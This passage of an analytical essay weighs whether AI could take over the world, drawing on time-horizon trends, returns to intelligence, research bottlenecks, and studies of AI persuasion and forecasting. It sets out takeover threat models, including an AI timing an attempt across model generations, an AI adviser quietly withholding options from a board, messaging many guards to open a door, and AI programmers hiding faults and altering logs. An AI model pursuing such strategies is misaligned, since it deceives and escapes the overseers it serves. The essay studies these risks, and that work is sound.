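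The argument works only if defenders use their tools and can trust them. A hospital may run old software for a decade after a safer version appears. Monitoring models that are copies of the system they watch may share its aims. Companies are also giving AI systems more money, passwords and authority, which lowers the capability needed for a takeover, and nobody has measured whether their security improvements outweigh this.

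### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives the same tasks to AI models and to skilled people, and measures difficulty by how long the people take. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

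This is strong evidence that models can carry out long chains of steps without help, as any takeover would presumably involve. It is therefore better evidence about the near-term reading of the claim than an exam score. The trend is also solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

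The horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal steps on the scale also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A capability threshold expressed in hours would have both problems.

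Success half the time is also too low a standard for a takeover, if one failure would alert everybody. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and completes tasks of 27 hours half the time. The length it can complete with probability p is then:

27 × log(p) / log(0.5) hours

For 80% reliability this gives about 8.7 hours, and for 99% only about 23 minutes. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate and can correct some of them. But they show that a model with an impressive horizon can still be far less reliable than a secret plan would require.

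The larger problem is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and the times are for someone new to the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

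Models also do worse on the messy work of real companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts.

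That conclusion is reasonable for forecasts about replacing employees. It is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI doesn't have to be a good employee to be dangerous. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, and models improve fastest on tasks of that kind. Persuading a company's directors to trust an adviser over several years has no such clear result, and no time horizon measures it. In the example of systems A and B, METR's figures cover the hacking route much better than the persuasion route, which the best-known form of the any-channel argument depends on.

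### Microsoft and the dragons

All these proposals assume that there is a threshold worth finding. Barnett and colleagues expect a wide middle range instead of a sharp line. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily switch it off like a tool, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. AI systems in the range could resist control in some situations but not others, and people would have time to notice and correct problems.

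They make the same point about genetic engineering. If each generation of parents had slightly cleverer children, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but it would be wrong to say that humanity had only one try at making the technology safe. They also cite OpenAI's experience between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when it released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and the models became much easier to control.

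Yudkowsky and Soares answered a related objection with the analogy that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because they would attack once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is a fair complaint about the analogy, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but claims that they can't learn from a sufficiently catastrophic mistake with a stronger one. This can be true even if AI's power grows smoothly.

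Suppose that the chance of a successful takeover, if a system tried, is 1% for the first generation of AI, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% for the next four. The series has no sharp line. If the first generation tries, it will almost certainly fail, and people will be warned. If none tries until the fifth, the first attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding. Whether people get a warning therefore depends on when systems first try, which the gradual rise in these chances doesn't determine.

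Waiting is also risky for the AI, however. A third-generation system that holds back will probably be retired before the fifth generation exists, and its successors may not share its goals. It would have to choose between a 20% chance of succeeding now and relying on those successors later. Systems in that position might well try too early, which would produce the failed attempts that Barnett and colleagues are counting on. The dragons in the analogy don't face this choice, since each of them lives to be fully grown.

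Microsoft is also a poor guide to how long the middle range will last. It has been powerful for decades without coming much closer to ruling the world, and its employees could refuse to help if it tried. AI systems are moving through the range quickly. If the range corresponded to a hundredfold increase in METR's time horizon, they would cross it in about two years at the present rate. That is enough time to correct many mistakes, if people notice them, but far less than the generations that genetic engineering would take. The estimate assumes that power grows in proportion to the time horizon, but a system that can work ten times as long on its own may gain much less than ten times the power.

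## Whether extra intelligence buys less and less power

A system that becomes ten times as capable may gain much less than ten times the power. Many critics of the any-channel argument believe that intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of intelligence adds less power than the one before. Some believe that people are already close to the point where being cleverer stops helping.

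Diminishing returns could put a takeover far off or make it impossible, depending on whether power keeps growing with ability or levels off. Suppose overwhelming power takes 100 points and each doubling of ability adds 10. A system that starts at zero needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times its original ability. That threshold exists but may be out of reach for a long time, which would defeat the near-term reading of the claim. If power instead levels off at 80 points, no level of ability is enough, and the channel-by-channel reading fails too.

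The returns to extra intelligence may also differ between wealth, science and political power. Researchers have good data on wealth, some on science and very little on political power, the subject of the any-channel argument.

### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But they argue that it will have much less of an advantage at running a company or a country, because plans that take years to produce results depend on events that nobody can predict.

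They compare an AI that makes long-term plans with people who have AI tools of their own. In their example, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other firm entirely. For humans to lose control, they say, AIs with long-term goals would have to exist, and in several key fields no other kind of AI could be powerful. They doubt the second condition and make six claims against it:

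1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less extra skill at processing information helps.
2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system.
3. Data and computing power may limit an AI's performance however good its software is.
4. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, the useful signal may shrink exponentially as the wait for the reward grows.
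5. Developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it.

The last two claims are mainly about what an AI will want. METR's time horizons have risen to 27 hours despite the claimed limits of reinforcement learning, though a takeover might require planning over years.

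The claim about long plans matters most here. Barak and Edelman illustrate it with weather forecasts. Sophisticated models are much better than simple rules at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until they do no better than a rule of thumb. If business and politics are similar, a brilliant strategist can predict events only a little further ahead than a competent one.

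But people can often control what they can't predict. An engineer who builds a dam doesn't know which days it will rain next spring, but the dam still works. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI could collect them without a detailed forecast. Unpredictability is a bigger problem for a plan with many branches than for a simple plan to gather resources.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Barak and Edelman had overlooked a route to losing control that needs no special talent for long-term planning. If a company rewarded an AI programmer for results, the AI might use its short-term skills to hide faults, alter logs or mislead users. If the company trained away every trick it noticed, it might be left with systems whose deception it couldn't detect. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers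 kept using roughly the same methods.

Most of Christiano's reply concerns an AI's goals, but it also weakens the argument that extra intelligence brings less and less power. Breaking into a computer or deceiving an inspector takes hours or days, and extra ability may help a great deal with both. An AI that plans no better than a human executive could still gain power through a series of such tasks.

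### Ability, pay and high office

Barak and Edelman support their claim with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, taken from research by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for Swedish men. A man with a score of 1 did better than about 84% of them.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
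| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies on tests of cognitive ability but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman say that if skill at processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They add that companies, given how much they pay chief executives, would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

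Christiano thought almost nothing followed from these scores. He took chief executives' high pay and their ability to move between companies as some evidence that their cognitive ability matters a lot.

A simple model shows why leaders' modest scores are weak evidence of diminishing returns. Suppose that success depends on cognitive ability and on many other things, such as drive, family and luck, and that ability and success have a correlation of 0.3. If both follow a bell curve, people three standard deviations above average in success are, on average, only 0.9 standard deviations above average in ability, close to the figure for the heads of large companies. Yet in this model each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to a person's expected success. The Swedish scores suggest that cognitive ability is not the main thing that sets leaders apart, but that can be true without diminishing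 returns.

The same model gives little support for expecting near-omnipotence. It predicts that a mind ten standard deviations above average in ability, and average in everything else, would on average be three standard deviations above average in success, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. But nobody knows whether a line fitted to humans holds so far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman doubt that anything new happens above that range. Once a computer passes a fairly low level of complexity, it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think people made a similar transition long ago, and that individual intelligence has not held humanity back since language developed. On this view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more work. But two computers that can run the same programs may differ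 a billionfold in speed, and time is limited in a contest for power.

The relationship between intelligence and success near the top would be better evidence than leaders' average scores. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the army cognitive test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

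This looks like a plateau in the returns to intelligence, but *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* responds to Keuschnigg and colleagues with evidence that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. It finds this both when averaging earnings at each level of ability and when averaging ability at each level of earnings. The Swedish result is also limited to men, one country and cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out.

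In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied the cognitive scores, non-cognitive scores and heights, all measured at age 18, of a million Swedish men, including nearly all the country's male chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% for the three traits combined. Pay rose almost linearly with these traits, but the correlation was fairly low. In an earlier version of the paper, Adams and colleagues (2014) calculated that the traits explained less than a quarter of the extra pay that chief executives receive.

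Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals mostly in non-cognitive ability, which includes traits such as emotional stability. An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics would lack much of what gets people promoted. If it were also unusually good at staying calm and winning people over, it might have more of those qualities, but these data can't show how far that combination would take it.

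Some very able people may also not want to run anything. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the cleverest workers think the pressure and uncertainty of the top job aren't worth the money. If so, leaders' average scores understate how much ability could help someone who wanted power. Cegłowski similarly describes a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski takes this as a reason to think an AI might be equally idle, but it doesn't show what the roommate could have achieved if he had tried.

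### Cats, emus and a desert island

Cegłowski's 2016 talk, on his site Idle Words, gives the best-known examples of intelligence that fails to produce control. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence would not have helped and he might still have failed. When the Australian army set out to kill emus in the 1930s, the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up. Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip.

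A few months later, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* took up each example. People are much easier to influence through speech or text than cats are, because they cooperate with strangers and act on abstract ideas. They also work for money, so an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there.

This is a good answer. A cat understands almost no speech, so talking to it would give even an unlimited mind almost no influence over it. Barak and Edelman's own example, a dog that won't give up a bone, has the same weakness. The cat example still shows that a large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee influence over a very different kind of mind. That might protect people from an alien intelligence that knew nothing about them, but developers train AI on an enormous amount of human writing.

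MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favor the cleverer side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Australia also sent only a few soldiers with two machine guns against the emus. Humans could have wiped out the emus if they had cared enough, so the episode is better evidence of how much effort Australia was willing to make than of the limits of intelligence.

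The desert island example is harder to dismiss. MIRI replies that a server farm could hold a village of Einsteins who instantly share what they learn. That addresses the isolation of a single genius but not the lack of tools, since a thousand Einsteins on the island would still have no chip factory. The better reply is that the people who read an AI's messages own factories, so an AI with a text channel isn't cut off from tools as someone on an island would be.

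### Falling returns in chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a more precise case in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points. Felten argued that if designing better AI is like this, self-improving machines will progress barely faster than linearly and will not cause an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

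Some readers objected to using the Elo scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that Elo ratings could be converted into numbers that grow exponentially and predict the same results. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before anybody argued about AI. But if either scale is valid, a straight line on one of them doesn't show how intelligence in general grows.

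Felten also estimated how much chess programs could still improve. By 2018 the best programs made so few mistakes that perfect play seemed to correspond to a rating of only about 3,600. The program Stockfish was rated about 3,400, so by that estimate more intelligence could add at most about 200 points.

Those 200 points make little difference against a human opponent. The best human players are rated about 2,850. By the Elo formula, a program rated 3,400 would score 96% against one of them, and a perfect player would score 99%. The returns to better play have almost run out, but only at a level far above the best humans.

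In a contest, each side's ability matters relative to the other's. The critics are right that chess programs have little left to gain, but that would be reassuring only if the plateau were near the human level. Chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas an AI that begins with a chat window faces opponents who have armies, banks and power stations. It would therefore need a much greater advantage in skill to get a similar result.

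### Projects that have to wait

Science is the field where people have worked out the limits on intelligence most carefully. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes that people ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has every reason to believe in the benefits of AI, but he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots is little use when it has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that can similarly run short when intelligence is plentiful:

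- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace
- data, which particle physicists, for example, lack however ingenious they are
- predictability, because some systems are chaotic
- permission from people, including laws, habits and clinical trials
- room within the laws of physics

Legal limits restrain a hostile AI less than the other limits do. Amodei says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but an AI seeking power might ignore a rule that delays a law-abiding laboratory for years.

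The effect of such bottlenecks is easy to calculate. Suppose that 20% of a project's time goes to steps that thinking can't shorten, and that an AI does everything else k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

The project goes 3.6 times as fast if k is 10, 4.8 times as fast if k is 100, and 5 times as fast with unlimited intelligence. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

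Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also takes spending into account. Let x be the share of a laboratory's spending that goes to tasks AI can't do, and suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at all the others. In a field with bottlenecks of typical strength, research then speeds up by a factor of 1/x². If x is 20%, research goes 25 times as fast. It goes five times as fast because the other tasks no longer take any time, and five times as fast again because the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the tasks that remain. The second gain disappears if extra spending can't speed up those tasks, as when researchers must wait for cells to divide.

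According to Jones, about a third of research spending goes to machines, buildings and materials, and the rest to people. If that third became infinitely productive, the rate of progress would only slightly more than double. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and did them infinitely well, the rate would quadruple. If it took over 90% of them, progress would be 225 times as fast. The number of tasks an AI can do matters most, and brilliance at a few of them adds little. Jones therefore expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

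Better thinking can also shrink the bottleneck. If the 20% consists of ten experiments in a row, and a better design halves their number, the limit on the speedup rises from fivefold to tenfold. A clever researcher might choose a different project that needs no slow experiments. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the obstacles over time, though not around the laws of physics.

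Amodei gives biology as an example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks more talented researchers could make ten times as many. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a missing idea is sometimes the bottleneck, but weaker evidence for the factor of ten, because people remember the discoveries that could have come sooner and can't list the ideas that would have failed.

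Bottlenecks slow a takeover plan more than they change its final result. If they hold an AI to five times human speed, a plan that would take human conspirators ten years still takes two, which gives people time to notice. This is a strong objection to any story in which an AI invents nanotechnology within days, but a weaker one to a plan that uses hacking and persuasion, which requires fewer experiments.

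### Clever machines in a familiar economy

In July 2026, after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old algebra problem, the economics writer Noah Smith asked on his blog Noahpinion why so little else had changed. Smith thinks machines smarter than people have arrived. Yet people still drive to work and collect a paycheck, employment has held up, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing.

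Smith reports several explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has an optimum, so improving it is like rounding a ball that eventually becomes nearly a sphere. The writer Clifford Sosin says that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in many areas, such as predicting elections, chance causes most of the remaining errors and trained people already perform close to the limit.

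Smith himself had earlier raised a similar possibility. He wrote that Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch. It may be impossible to choose lunch much better than people already do. If so, an AI could far exceed human ability at some tasks and barely exceed it at others, and the any-channel argument would depend on whether persuasion is more like mathematics or more like choosing lunch.

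Even if Chollet is right, Smith expects AI to matter enormously, for reasons that don't require it to be much smarter than a person. Companies can run as many copies of it as they can build data centers for. It could absorb know-how now spread over thousands of employees, such as the many small tricks that let the German company Zeiss make the world's best mirrors. And it might learn to exploit regularities in nature that are too complicated for any human to understand.

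An unchanged economy in 2026 is weak evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence, because companies take time to deploy AI. They have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Felten noted in 2018 that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades while society had changed only gradually. Slow deployment and diminishing returns both fit what has happened so far. Growth should pick up as companies adapt if slow deployment is the cause, but not if intelligence has little more to offer.

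The economy is also an indirect guide to power, since it reflects what companies have chosen to do with AI that mostly follows instructions.

### Advisers and the people they advise

Limited evidence suggests that greater cognitive ability brings little extra political power. Members of parliament and mayors score below doctors on cognitive ability, and Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to it. This fits Patel's view that power comes mostly from authority and trust. But we can't tell from these scores what would happen if one candidate could talk privately with every voter.

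Barak and Edelman think people would refuse to hand over authority in any case. They expect company boards to want an AI adviser that recommends one decision at a time and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as market share. They expect boards to distrust an AI chief executive whose strategy is too complicated to explain, so that the company has to obey it blindly for years before finding out whether the strategy works.

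That is probably right about boards, but the any-channel argument is about systems like the adviser. An adviser doesn't need to win an election or impress a board if someone who has done so usually takes its advice. Some people might agree to act as its public face for money and status. One system could also advise thousands of executives and officials at once, which no human adviser can do.

The adviser's power would then depend on how often those people overruled it. The adviser's explanations protect them only if they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. A board can check afterward whether market share rose, but it may never learn that the adviser left out an option that would have been better for the company but worse for the adviser.

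## Measured gains in persuasion, forecasting and handicap games

An adviser that people can overrule can gain control only by persuading them, and it can plan only as far as it can foresee their reactions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", including teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

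Researchers can test these predictions on existing models, which is true of few objections to the any-channel argument. The predictions concern headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. If trained people already perform close to the limit set by chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still have little advantage over them in politics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls both predictions baseless and says events are already proving them false.

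### What makes a model more persuasive

Early evidence favored the skeptics. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

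A model in a chat window can also answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

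Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's opinions by almost 12 points. If the trend continued, doubling that effect through scale alone would take about 25 million times as much computing power.

Other improvements took much less computing power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat an August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training done after a model has learned from a large body of text. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised a small, freely available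 model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The best combination of these methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. So returns to model size flattened, but developers had other ways to make models more persuasive. Some of these made models less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

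The instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction helped Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. In the same paper, conversations with a model raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a real campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. But the video was shorter and its viewers couldn't argue back, so some of the difference may come from the format.

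### AI against debaters and canvassers

A fairer test gives humans and models the same format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing comparisons and found no significant difference in persuasiveness overall. Differences in model, conversation design and subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive the best model can be in a long conversation.

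*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. People discussed one of ten British policy issues by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

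| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, spent studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
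| AI models | A written instruction to use information | About 13 |

No individual was reliably more persuasive than the AI, and the largest estimated effect for humans was 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI's 13-point effect did not exceed the 15.9 points that the 2025 experiments had suggested was possible. The two studies used different issues and control groups, but together they show no sign of a steep rise in persuasiveness.

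The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted the shift in opinion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison with people paid for success, had linked a model's advantage partly to emphatic wording, but the AI in the 2026 experiments used less of it than the humans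 did.

This result partly supports both sides. The AI's arguments were no more persuasive than a champion debater's when both used the same number of words. On that measure, the critics may be right that people are close to the ceiling. But an AI in a real chat window can write without a speed limit. The result also makes Yudkowsky's phrase "medium-bandwidth channel" somewhat more concrete. In this experiment, a channel that carried about 50 words every 90 seconds was narrow enough to remove the AI's advantage.

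### From opinions to costly help

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To have lasting influence, an AI would have to keep talking to people, as an adviser does. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future study.

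A takeover would also require people to do things, such as lend the AI money or give it a password. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

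The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with it, but it mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. Arguing from facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The large literature on changing opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would act on an AI's request.

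The effects also shrank when the task took effort. In the first experiment, participants could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that result depended on a single petition.

In the last of the 2026 experiments on persuasion by experts, 18 professional canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

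Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not accept this as a refutation. They objected to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. Giving up £1 is easier still, and none of these experiments asked anyone to risk a job or break a rule. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points instead to suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and to a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a skilled human manipulator would contribute to such decisions more often.

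Their prediction about persuasion, as they worded it, is therefore still untested. But their reason for it is now weaker, because trained persuaders turned out to be much less persuasive than is possible in a text conversation.

Average effects can mislead in either direction about an AI that needs only one person's help. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of persuading any given guard to open a door, and the AI can write to 500 guards. If its failures go unnoticed, it has a 99% chance of persuading at least one. But if each guard also has a 5% chance of reporting the message, which ends the attempt, the AI succeeds only about one time in six. In this example, the guards' willingness to report matters more than a few extra points of persuasiveness, and the experiments did not measure anything similar.

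### Forecasting at the level of experts

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a chance q of happening and a forecaster says p, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by irreducible error. A forecast of 60% adds only 0.01, so an excellent forecaster and a good one can have similar scores.

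But the limit depends on what a forecaster knows. Someone with better information might see that, of the events that look 70% likely, half have a 95% chance and half have a 45% chance. Their expected score on the whole group would then be about 0.15 instead of 0.21. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that people can't tell from their own limited understanding how random the world is.

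The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

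Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute that made the comparison acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable as the gap widens.

Live contests avoid this problem. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots competes each season with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots were 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who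 works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges that they are close.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, since the bots have matched experts but not outperformed them. The next few seasons will be a better test. If people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should level off about where they are now. The prediction will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead and stay there.

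One result hints that forecasting accuracy is near a ceiling. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price. None of the 527 human and AI entries reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already contain nearly everything anyone could know, or these two entries may have stayed close to the price, in which case their similar scores are weak evidence about their skill. Either way, a forecaster that can't beat the market price can't get rich by betting against it, which rules out one simple way of turning foresight into power.

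Forecasting contests leave out most of what an AI adviser seeking power would need to predict. Contestants predict elections, wars and prices that they don't influence. The adviser would have to predict how particular people would respond to its own messages. It might have read years of their email, and some of them might be trying to outwit it.

### Lee's case that the world is not a chess game

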